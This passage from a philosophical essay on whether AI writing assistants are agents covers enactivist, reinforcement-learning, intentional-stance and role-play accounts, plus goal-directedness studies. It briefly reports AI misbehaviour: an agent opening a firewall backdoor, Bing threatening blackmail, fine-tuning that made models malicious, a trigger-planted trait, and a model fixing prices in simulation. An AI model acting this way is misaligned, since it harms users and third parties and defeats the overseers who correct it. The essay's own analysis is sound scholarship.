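People often pursue goals set by others. A secretary who types a letter for an employer did not choose the letter's purpose, but is plainly an agent. Many definitions of agency don't specify where an agent's goals must come from. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, for instance, describe agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents.

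*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran and colleagues, allows an agent's norms to come from society, provided that the individual internalises them, succeeds or fails by them, and is affected by the result. The reply therefore defeats only the cruder demand that agents invent their own goals, which the paper does not make. The secretary meets the paper's requirement. A botched letter may embarrass the secretary or lead to dismissal, and the secretary can refuse to type a threat. An assistant's rejected draft stays in the conversation, and a note about it may go into the assistant's memory, but neither helps keep the assistant in existence. The maker may withdraw an assistant that writes bad letters, as it would any faulty product.

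The employee reply works only if agency doesn't require a stake, and there is some reason to think it doesn't. Suppose the secretary has already resigned, has another job and doesn't care what happens to the letter. Typing it is still something the secretary does. An enactivist would answer that the secretary still has many other concerns, and that the ability to act at all depends on having them. So the example shows that an agent can perform a particular action without a stake in its outcome, but not that an agent could have no stake in anything.

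Goals that nobody assigned do not meet the enactivist demand either. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for the tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own. It opens with a report by Alibaba researchers that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside address and effectively opened a backdoor in the company's firewall. An enactivist would still need evidence that this behaviour helped to sustain the system, since behaviour that surprises its designers may be a side effect of training.

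### Lasting dispositions

Another reply is that training can give a model lasting dispositions. An assistant that reliably makes letters polite, whoever is using it, seems to bring something of its own to each request. This comes closer to meeting the enactive demand, because Barandiaran and Almendros themselves describe a person's identity as a mesh of habits that the person's actions sustain.

People strengthen a habit by acting on it. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so writing polite letters doesn't make it more polite. Reinforcement learning is closer to habit, because the model's outputs lead to changes in the weights that produce later outputs. An assistant that rewrites its own memory notes has a similar but smaller feedback loop. But in neither case would the disposition weaken without use, as a neglected habit does. The reply could meet the demand in principle,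 but present assistants would need dispositions that depend much more closely on their activity.

It is also uncertain how stable these dispositions are. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents built on language models should not be treated as normal agents capable of sustaining coherent goals, because they inherit the models' unpredictability and tendency to hallucinate, even with memory and tools added. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested a model on a narrower task, reaching a goal in a two-dimensional grid. The model's performance varied with the difficulty of the grid, but stayed the same when the researchers changed the grid without changing its difficulty. This is some evidence of steady pursuit, though the researchers supplied the goal.

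*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in an Open-Ended Task* (2026) examined how models choose their own goals. Different models chose in distinct ways, and their choices differed from people's. Such dispositions matter when a user asks an assistant only to "improve" a letter, because the assistant must decide what counts as an improvement. They don't give the model a stake, though, since nothing happens to it if it chooses badly.

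### Butlin's alternative

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, rejects the requirement that an agent have a stake. Butlin sets aside the enactive account as too focused on biology and looks for a system's goals in how it learned to behave.

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action when learning has connected it to an internal state because of what that state indicates. A bird learns to peck at red pellets because a certain state of its visual system indicates red pellets, which taste good. Butlin objects that this theory counts too many things as action. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" when its internal state indicated a panda, but it isn't pursuing anything.

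Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks a history of learning from the consequences of its outputs. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the system sees an input, produces an output and receives the correct answer. Its output has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward rather than the correct answer, and its output helps determine the next situation. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It had to learn which moves were worth making even when they earned no points immediately.

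DQN does this by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If a move brings no immediate reward but leads to a situation with valuable options, the error is positive and the estimate for that move goes up. Repeating this passes credit back along the sequence of moves that led to the reward. The system learns to make some moves because of what they make possible later, which Butlin calls instrumental behaviour.

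For Butlin, an agent is a system that produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning that was sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. A trained system that no longer learns can still be an agent, because its outputs result from that earlier learning. A copy that learned by supervised imitation would not be an agent, even if it made the same moves. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that reinforcement learners that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

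A clear example of agency under one theory may not qualify under the other. Barandiaran and colleagues consider the bacterium a clear case of agency, but its swimming comes mainly from evolution rather than learning, so it would probably not qualify under Butlin's definition. DQN qualifies under Butlin's definition but has no stake in anything.

Butlin concludes that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its predictions during training never affect what text it sees next. It is less clear how his definition applies to assistants also fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on people's ratings. Suppose the model writes one reply and receives one score. If each word counts as an output, earlier words change the situation for later ones and the reward depends on the whole sequence, so training can favour an opening sentence because of what it makes possible. If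 the whole reply counts as a single output, the training resembles a bandit problem, in which a system learns which option earns the most reward but its choices don't change the situation. Butlin denies that systems built for such problems are generally agents. When he discusses translation software, he treats the whole sentence as the output, which favours counting the whole reply as one output.

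Training over many steps fits Butlin's definition better. If an assistant learns by reinforcement to search a mailbox, read the results and then write a reply, it must learn that a useful search makes a better reply possible. On his account, this assistant has a good claim to minimal agency, and a spelling checker that follows fixed rules has none.

An assistant can have a goal in this sense without wanting what the user wants. If raters preferred letters that sounded forceful, training would have favoured whatever made them sound that way, and the tenant's interest in a quick repair would have counted only so far as the raters noticed it. Ward adds that a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its goal. This is compatible with Butlin's account, because he uses "goal" for a standard set by the system's history of learning, whether or not the system represents it. But Ward's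 point does mean that knowing how developers trained an assistant is not enough to predict what it will pursue in a new situation.

Butlin's theory better explains why the assistant deleted the offer, because it considers whether past consequences shaped that kind of edit. To explain why the deletion mattered to the tenant and not to the assistant, the enactive theory is more useful. If an agent is just something that behaves for the sake of an outcome, Butlin's theory is enough, and requiring a stake as well needs a separate defence.

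### Does agency need consciousness?

Neither theory mentions experience. Few people believe that bacteria have experiences, and Barandiaran and colleagues count a bacterium as an agent without raising the question. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) also holds that agency implies neither intelligence nor consciousness, and gives the Venus flytrap as an example. But it suggests that artificial agency may require learning through interaction with the physical world, which would supply inputs and internal states that the software around a model had not wholly constructed. An assistant that handles only text and mailboxes would not meet this requirement. The paper adds that even physical interaction might not be enough to give a system an objective of its own.

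Arguments that agency requires consciousness often begin with what acting feels like. Barandiaran and Almendros contrast reaching for a bicycle with being blown towards it by the wind, and mention the sense of direction and intention that comes with reaching. But people may recognise their own actions by this sense without it being what makes them actions. A driver on a familiar road changes gear with hardly any awareness of doing so, and the gear change is still the driver's action.

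Better arguments for requiring experience concern moral agency, the capacity to act in ways that can deserve praise or blame. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Kenneth Einar Himma argues that every part of the standard account of moral agency presupposes consciousness, so a machine could be a moral agent only if it were conscious. A moral agent must be able to choose freely and to understand the difference between right and wrong, and Himma doubts that either makes sense without conscious deliberation. He also argues that it must make sense to hold a moral agent accountable, which includes punishing it. Punishment is meant to be unpleasant, and nothing can be unpleasant for a system that has no experiences.

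Carissa Véliz reaches a similar conclusion in *Moral zombies* (2021) with a different argument. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. Véliz argues that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because one has to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. In her view, a system that feels nothing doesn't value anything, even if it has a ranked list of things labelled "values", so it cannot act for moral reasons.

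One objection to Himma's point about punishment is that courts fine companies, which feel nothing, and the fines make sense because they change what companies do. Himma could answer that the fines work through people who do mind losing money. The few people born unable to feel physical pain are a harder case for Véliz's argument, because they can still understand that it is wrong to injure others. But they have suffered in other ways, so their case shows only that a moral agent need not have felt the particular harm in question. It doesn't refute the broader claim that a being that had never felt anything could not understand why harm matters.

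Even if both arguments succeed, they count only against moral agency, as Keshet's did. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada treats reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems, then asks separately whether such an agent could be responsible for what it does.

### Could agency give an assistant moral standing?

A being has moral standing if its interests matter for their own sake. Babies have it without being moral agents, since we owe them care but do not blame them. Philosophers usually tie moral standing to the capacity to feel, but *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that a sufficiently robust form of agency could be enough, even without consciousness, and that some AI systems may have the relevant features in the near future. It concludes that the chance of such systems having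 moral standing is realistic enough for AI companies to start assessing their systems, though it does not claim that either premise is certain or that present systems have moral standing.

They have in mind a much more demanding kind of agency than DQN's. At the lowest of their three levels, a system sets and pursues goals through states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions. At the next level, it can also reflect on those states and endorse or reject them. At the highest, it can also assess them rationally and act on general principles.

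A spelling checker does not reach the lowest level. A chat assistant might have something like beliefs about the letter it is editing, but its nearest equivalent to a desire, the aim of making the letter firmer, comes from the user's request and lasts only as long as the conversation. An inbox assistant with memory and a standing instruction is a better candidate, because it keeps an aim from one day to the next and plans how to fulfil it. But whether its states are really beliefs and desires is as contested as whether it has intentions.

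AI writing assistants are further from reflection, which would require them to evaluate their own aims and change them as a result. In 2025 Ward knew of no study that had tested any AI system for this ability. An assistant that reread its letter and took out the threat would have revised a draft. To be reflective in this sense, it would have to evaluate whether it should aim to make letters firmer, and change what it did next as a result.

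## Is agency a matter of degree?

A spelling checker and an inbox assistant may both lack intentions, reflection and a stake in the outcome, but one underlines a word, while the other can read a landlord's email and answer it. Some philosophers therefore treat agency as something a system can have more or less of, or have in some respects but not others. Others think there must still be a line between agents and everything else.

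### Predicting a system by its goals

Many views of the first kind draw on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a chess program predicts its moves by supposing that it wants to capture the queen and knows where the queen is. They don't need to find that desire inside the program. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts a version of this view as a minimal standard, on which a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does.

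A table never moves, so ascribing goals to it explains nothing. A pocket calculator does more, but Dung argues that saying it "wants" the right answer adds nothing either, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state. Dung adds that goals in this sense do not depend on an observer's taste, because the patterns are in the system's behaviour whether or not anyone looks for them.

Suppose the tenant predicts the assistant's edits by assuming that it wants the heating repaired. That assumption predicts a clear demand, but not the deletion of an offer that might have kept the landlord cooperative. The assumption that it wants the letter to sound firm predicts the sharper tone, the deletion and the threat. But so does the assumption that it writes what firm letters usually contain, which mentions no goal. As long as both assumptions predict equally well, the stance gives no reason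 to prefer the one with the goal. Their predictions would differ only in unusual cases, such as a letter to a landlord who responds badly to firmness.

### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, requires less for agency than Dennett does. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Van Lier discusses Floridi's claim that systems like ChatGPT can act successfully without any need to understand, which Floridi calls agency without intelligence. In earlier work with J. W. Sanders, Floridi defined an agent as a system that starts a change in its environment, has an effect on it or exerts power over it. Floridi and Sanders accepted that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake.

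Van Lier objects that under this definition "agent" means little more than "cause", so adjectives such as "moral" or "rational" have to make all the important distinctions. Van Lier also denies that ChatGPT writes without intelligence, because a person has to choose the prompt, judge the result and correct it. This second objection is less convincing now than in 2023, when van Lier made it about chatbots, because someone who gives an inbox assistant a standing instruction may never read the replies it sends. Such changes in products don't affect the objection to the definition.

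### Profiles

Dung describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Some of them have a minimal and a more demanding form. For example, a system is minimally autonomous if it can start its own behaviour, which ChatGPT can't do without a prompt, and highly autonomous if it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without help. A language model that only gives text to a person has none, while one that controls a virtual environment under human supervision has a little. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which Dung suggests may require the ability to reflect on those reasons and accept or reject them.

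A system's scores make up its profile. One system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Often neither system meets this condition, so the two can't be ranked overall. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy in Dung's sense but score highly on every other dimension.

Chai and Railton describe agency in terms of seven capacities. Representation is the capacity to detect and represent the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours. Goal-directedness is having or acquiring goals and using internal resources to pursue them. Expectation is assigning an expected value to each available behaviour, and decision-making is selecting and starting one based on that value or some other criterion. Planning and self-monitoring cover sequences of actions over time.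 Learning is detecting when results differ from expectations and revising the expectations. Autonomy is the capacity to do all this more or less without outside control.

Chai and Railton give a sponge larva a low agency profile. It can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty is similar. They see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people keep its limitations in mind.

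Profiles make comparisons more precise, but they don't settle the disputes about intention and experience. Dung's account includes intentionality as a dimension, but someone still has to decide what score a language model deserves on it. A profile also doesn't show which dimension matters for a given purpose. Efficacy matters most to a tenant deciding whether to connect an email account to the assistant, while intentionality matters most to someone deciding whether to blame the assistant.

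### What is "up to" an assistant?

Van Lier prefers a threshold and, following the philosopher Helen Steward, defines an agent as something that things can be "up to". *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) gives the example of a cat, for which pushing a glass off the table is up to it but shedding hair is not. Others can predict an agent's behaviour to some extent from its kind, history and surroundings, but the agent can depart from the pattern. Van Lier notes that a language model's partly random output looks similar, though Keshet's point that sampling is not choosing applies here too. Van Lier also asks whether a model can choose not to respond.

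Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil develop this idea into a model. An agent's actions depend on its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can interact with its surroundings, a set it can extend) and its environment, and they affect these factors in turn. In their model, an agent must also develop goals beyond those it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack open other objects.

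Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought that the language models of 2024 did not meet their conditions for agency, but that separate systems already had the necessary parts. Coscientist, which ran on GPT-4, designed and carried out chemistry experiments using four modules, including a web search and a controller for laboratory equipment. It couldn't add modules, and it kept nothing from one experiment to the next. The characters in Smallville, a simulated town, remembered what they had done and changed their plans when one of them invited others to a Valentine's party. They met the conditions inside the simulation but had no effect outside it. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil expected that someone would soon combine the two designs in a system that met their conditions.

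Some later systems come close. In July 2026 Chai and Railton wrote that most modern AI agents already have components for planning, memory, tool use and continual adaptation. An inbox assistant with memory has an accessible history, and it works in a real environment, where people send replies that nobody scripted. The assistant's repertoire is less convincing if only its maker or user can add tools. Whether it develops its own goals depends on how strict the requirement is. If changing plans because of a party is enough, an assistant that reads the landlord's reply and sets out to get a repair date has formed a goal too. If the new goal must outlast the original task, as the monkey's may, most writing assistants probably still fall short. A chat assistant without memory falls short on either reading because it has no accessible history.

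Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a threshold on practical grounds. They argue that people rely on machines but trust agents, and that it would be a mistake to remove a machine's safeguards because it resembled an agent. They are responding to Symons and Abumusab, who find it more useful to study the agency of language models in dimensions and degrees. But trust also comes in degrees. Parents may trust a child to feed the cat, for example, but not to sign a lease. A threshold is also compatible with degrees of agency. Dung's account has one too, since it doesn't count a system without even minimal goal-directedness as an agent. The disagreement is therefore about where the line belongs and what should change when a system crosses it.

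### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition distinguishes pursuing a goal from happening to produce the right result. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

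Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. In the formal version, p, q and the mouse's decision rule are variables in a causal graph, and the test is whether changing p or q changes the rule. The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for instance through repeated trials.

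*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) uses the same idea of an agent and proves that if a system adapts nearly optimally to every local change of this kind, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a causal model of its environment. A system needs much less information about its environment to adapt to only one such change.

To run the test on the letter, the tenant has to keep the request the same but change the effect of deleting the offer to wait. The tenant could add that the only heating engineer in town is away until the end of the month, and that this landlord ignores people who demand the impossible. Deleting the offer would now delay the repair. A spelling checker would make the same corrections as before, but a language model processes the new information as text and might keep the offer. If it did, it would have adapted during use without any change to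 its weights.

Writing "keep the offer" would not be a fair test, because the assistant would only have to follow an instruction. The tenant should also try adding an irrelevant fact of the same length, in case any extra text changes the result. The test can also help identify the goal. If the assistant keeps making the letter firmer when firmness will delay the repair, its behaviour tracks firmness rather than the repair.

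Adaptation in training instead changes the model itself. If the maker retrained the model using ratings from people who knew which letters had got heating repaired, the new model might routinely keep offers like the tenant's. The old one, given the same bare request, would go on deleting them. Kenton and colleagues note that most reinforcement learners would change their behaviour only if someone retrained them. They therefore count the system together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. Butlin's theory, by contrast, counts a trained system as an agent even after it stops learning.

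Language models don't fit neatly into this division, since a model that is told about a change can behave differently with the same weights. But it can't respond to a change that never reaches its input. A chat assistant doesn't see the landlord's answer unless the tenant pastes it in. An assistant with access to the inbox can read a refusal and write the next letter differently, and with memory it could also adjust its letters to later landlords.

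### Measuring goal-directedness

The causal test is about whether a system adapts at all. Other researchers have tried to measure how fully language models pursue a goal. Task results alone are a poor guide, because a system may do its best but lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model's performance with what its own abilities should have allowed:

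GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R* is the result expected if the model fully used its abilities. In an invented example, random choices produce towers averaging 14 cm, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. The model's goal-directedness is therefore (17 − 14)/(18 − 14), or 3/4.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block repeatedly, but the readings varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To estimate R*, the researchers gave the model a separate task of estimating a single block's height, then simulated the towers it would build if its errors were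 no larger than in that task.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Most models did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect a fairly stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained below what its abilities should have allowed.

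These models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's responses. The scores also reflect only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring early because of that training.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found a different weakness in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, using grids that contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. With no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The threat to withhold rent may have come from a similar association.

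They also trained classifiers to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58% of moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many errors might therefore come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But altering the model's internal state at a single layer did not change its moves, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model uses this map to choose them.

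Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that the same model sometimes failed to act on correct information. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and chose that direction anyway. Across 3,194 decisions, they estimated how much worse each move was than the best available one, judged by what the model seemed to believe and prefer. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. These estimates are uncertain because the inferred preferences predicted only 29.2% of new moves without reasoning and 45.2% with it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. In a more direct experiment, they gave the model reasoning text from a different decision, and its moves followed that text. This is evidence that written reasoning can steer what a model does.

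### Comparing the four types of assistant

The table grades the four types of assistant on Chai and Railton's seven capacities. The grades are for a checker that follows fixed rules and an inbox assistant that has memory and permission to send. They are judgements about what such products can do, not measurements.

| Capacity | Spelling and grammar checker | Chat assistant | Document editor | Inbox assistant |
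|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Low: detects word patterns | Medium: encodes the request and draft, but knows the landlord only through them | Medium: also has the whole document and its layout | High: also has past messages, new replies and a list of tools |
| Goal-directedness | Low: applies the maker's fixed standard of correctness | Medium: works towards the user's goal for one conversation | Medium: pursues the user's goal across many edits | High: keeps working on a standing instruction for days, though the user sets it |
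| Expectation | None: matches rules without estimating results | Unclear: can describe likely reactions, but may not use them to choose | Unclear: same reason as the chat assistant | Unclear: training may teach it which searches pay off |
| Decision-making | Low: a rule determines each mark | Medium: selects content and wording, but the user decides what to do with them | High: selects passages and changes them directly | High: selects which messages to answer and can send replies |
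| Planning and self-monitoring | None: treats errors one at a time | Low: can outline and revise, but sees no results outside the chat | Medium: works through steps and can check the changed text | Medium: can search, draft, check and follow up later |
| Learning | Low: at most adds words that the user saves | Low: adjusts to corrections, mostly within a conversation | Low: can use the user's objections in its next edit | Medium: sees replies and can keep notes, though its weights stay fixed |
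| Autonomy | Low: starts by itself, but can do very little | Low: waits for each request | Medium: makes many changes after one request | High: can start and finish while the user is away |

Leaving aside the expectation row, the inbox assistant scores at least as high as each of the others on every row and higher on at least one, so it has the most agency under Dung's rule. The checker and the chat assistant are harder to rank because the chat assistant can do far more, but the checker starts working without a prompt, which is what Dung means by minimal autonomy. If the checker, like the calculator, has no goals even in the minimal sense, Dung would not count it as an agent at all.

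The grades for expectation rest on the least evidence. A language model computes how likely each token is, which differs from how good the token's effects would be. The differences between the last three columns come largely from the surrounding software, since all three products could use the same language model.

### Are thermostats agents?

If a spelling checker has even a little agency, a thermostat seems to have some too. It detects the temperature and acts to keep the room at a set level without being prompted. An account of agency that includes thermostats may seem as empty as van Lier found Floridi's, which includes earthquakes.

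On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat isn't an agent because it doesn't adapt. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its creation process does meet the definition. Kenton and colleagues think that simple systems often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The same applies to a rule-based spelling checker and the people who wrote its rules.

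Dung's account probably has to count the thermostat as an agent because, unlike the calculator, it restores a particular state after a disturbance. The account is still stricter than Floridi's, since it excludes earthquakes, which restore nothing. Chai and Railton allow that even a motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic form of agency, a fixed response to a stimulus, but say that people don't think of it as having much agency. This answer is reasonable as long as little follows from calling something an agent. Having the most basic form of agency is not enough to make something trustworthy with a user's email. It would be a mistake to call a writing assistant an agent because it meets the lowest standard and then treat it as though it met a much higher one.

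A single score can also mislead. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, a working thermostat would arguably score a perfect 1, because it has very few abilities and uses them all. The assistant that edited the tenant's letter might score lower because it could have done more, such as asking whether to keep the offer.

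## Which thing would be the agent?

Suppose a week before the letter went out, the assistant had told the tenant it would never send anything without asking first. The tenant now wants to complain that it broke its word. "It" could mean the trained model, the conversation in which the promise appeared, the assistant as a character with a name and a polite manner, or the whole product. Some philosophers would add the tenant and the software working together. These things last for different lengths of time, and the complaint may make sense against only some of them.

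### The model and the conversation

The trained model is a very large set of numbers that stays the same until the maker changes it. It lasts long enough to keep a promise, but it serves many people at once, and the landlord might be using it to write a reply. If the model were the agent, it could be demanding the repair for the tenant while refusing it for the landlord. Any goals it had would have to be general tendencies left over from training, such as one towards forceful letters, since nothing in the numbers is about this tenant's heating. The tenant also can't correct the model, because a complaint in the chat doesn't change the numbers and only the maker can retrain it.

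A conversation doesn't last as long but is easier to correct. Its text contains the tenant's request, which is the nearest thing it has to a goal, and the assistant's earlier statements stay in the model's input. If the assistant had made the promise in the same conversation, the tenant could point to it, and the assistant would probably apologise. But the promise came a week earlier in a different chat, so if each conversation is a separate agent, the agent that sent the letter did not make the promise.

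### The assistant as a role

When people talk about "the assistant", they often mean the character. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe this character as a part that the model plays. Hidden text at the start of a conversation sets the scene and describes the assistant. The model then continues the text plausibly, as it would any other text, so it produces what such a speaker would say. The conversation adds to the description of the part as it grows, and may override it. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and claimed to be in love with them in February 2023. Rejected lovers and rogue computers are common in fiction, and a conversation can cue the model to play either part.

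The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor learns one part in advance, while the model can still produce any of a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that claims to have thought of one just gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. It could avoid this by writing the object down in notes that the player doesn't see, which reasoning models could do in their working-out.

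Shanahan and colleagues call the model, together with its sampling procedure and interface, a "simulator". They deny that it has beliefs, goals or agency of its own, even simulated ones. A character it simulates can have goals the way a character in a play does. On this account, the aim of making the letter firmer belonged to the helpful editor that the model was playing, not to the model.

This leaves the letter without a sender. Nobody dies when Macbeth kills Young Siward on stage, but the landlord received a real threat. If an actor really stabbed a colleague, we would blame the actor and not Macbeth, yet on the role-play account there is no actor with aims of its own behind the part. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, writing that once role play affects the world through tools such as email, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does starts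 to look "a little moot". Sun and Gualeni (2025), in *Between Puppet and Actor*, place AI agents between a puppet under the puppeteer's control and an actor who interprets a part while following a director. That describes the assistant's freedom over the wording quite well, but it doesn't settle whose act it was to send the letter.

### How training fixes the character

Shanahan and colleagues focused on models before fine-tuning, but developers have trained the assistants people now use to play one particular character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this later training refines one of the many characters a model has already learned to simulate, which they call "the Assistant". They think it is sensible to discuss the Assistant's goals and beliefs, as readers do with characters in a novel, even if it is risky to attribute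 goals and beliefs to the model itself.

Their evidence includes the finding that models trained to write insecure code in response to simple coding tasks also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each example implies about the character. Someone who sabotages code unasked may well be malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is only following instructions. Training examples can shape the Assistant even when they don't involve it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when a model was fine-tuned only on stories about human characters, the Assistant picked up traits from the characters it resembled. For example, if helpful, friendly people in the stories talked about crows when a certain trigger came up, the Assistant could learn to do so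 too.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the character inside three open models. They recorded each model's internal activity while it played 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and while it answered as itself. The roles differed mainly in how close they were to the default assistant, with consultants and reviewers near it and bards and hermits far away. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the assistant's end of this scale, Qwen 3 32B, which they had told to act as a debugger, stopped identifying itself as Qwen and introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

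Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant character. In simulated conversations, emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about AI drew the models away from it, while conversations about writing and coding stayed within the usual range. How close a model stayed to the character depended mostly on the user's latest message. Requests to edit and refine text kept it close, but requests for a specific authorial voice moved it away. By this measure, "Make it firmer" is a safer request than "write it as an embittered poet would."

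The Assistant also seems to remain partly present when the model plays someone else. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified an internal feature that leads a model to validate the user's emotions, and found it active in at least 99.5% of samples in each of the five roles tested. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) notes that some fine-tuned models can recognise their own writing, but base models cannot. It argues that if such a fine-tuned model has a self at all, that self is the Assistant character.

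These findings make the character a better candidate than it was in 2023. It persists across conversations as a pattern in the model, and changing that pattern changes what the model writes. A functionalist could say that if part of the pattern functions as a goal, it is a goal, even though it belongs to something that began as a character. But keeping promises also requires memory. A conscientious person with amnesia would still break them, and the Assistant can't deliberately keep one that it has no record of. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might make it more legitimate to talk of an AI agent's own needs and desires.

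There may also be a source of agency besides the character. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing pictures of the model. In one, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no purpose of its own. In the other, it is a "masked shoggoth", a monster that plays the Assistant for reasons nobody understands. In a simulation they mention, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise a business's profits and fixed prices with other sellers. They ask whether the character accounts for behaviour like that, and they are unsure how complete their theory is. If the second picture were right, correcting the character would not necessarily change the aims of the model that plays it.

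### The product and its identity problem

The tenant's complaint makes most sense when directed at the whole product, which combines a model with instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The product can store notes and standing instructions for months, so a goal can outlast a conversation. The tenant can correct it by editing a note or withdrawing its permission to send. A setting that requires confirmation would even enforce the assistant's promise, because ordinary software would block an unconfirmed email whatever the model generated. But if the maker replaced the model overnight, the product might interpret "firmer" differently, even though its name and notes stayed the same.

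Perrier and Bennett deny that such products are normal agents and trace the products' identity problem to four defects of the underlying model. The model is stateless, so it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next unless the software supplies it again. It is stochastic, so the same request can produce different results. It is semantically sensitive, so a small change in wording can produce a very different reply. It is also "linguistically intermediated", meaning everything reaches it as text, including the facts of the situation and the description of what it is supposed to be.

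Someone who delegates needs to know that they will be dealing with the same agent tomorrow. Perrier and Bennett break this into four conditions. An agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings and from other agents, remain the same agent during a session, persist from one session to another, and be consistent in what it says and does. A tenant who has watched the assistant handle five letters well has reason to trust it with a sixth only if these conditions more or less hold, because otherwise the first five may be little evidence of how well it will handle the next.

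Memory helps most with statelessness, since the assistant's notes could include an earlier promise. Perrier and Bennett reply that memory is only more input, which the model can still contradict. Memory also makes the agents harder to count, since two assistants can share a model but use different notes, or share some notes too.

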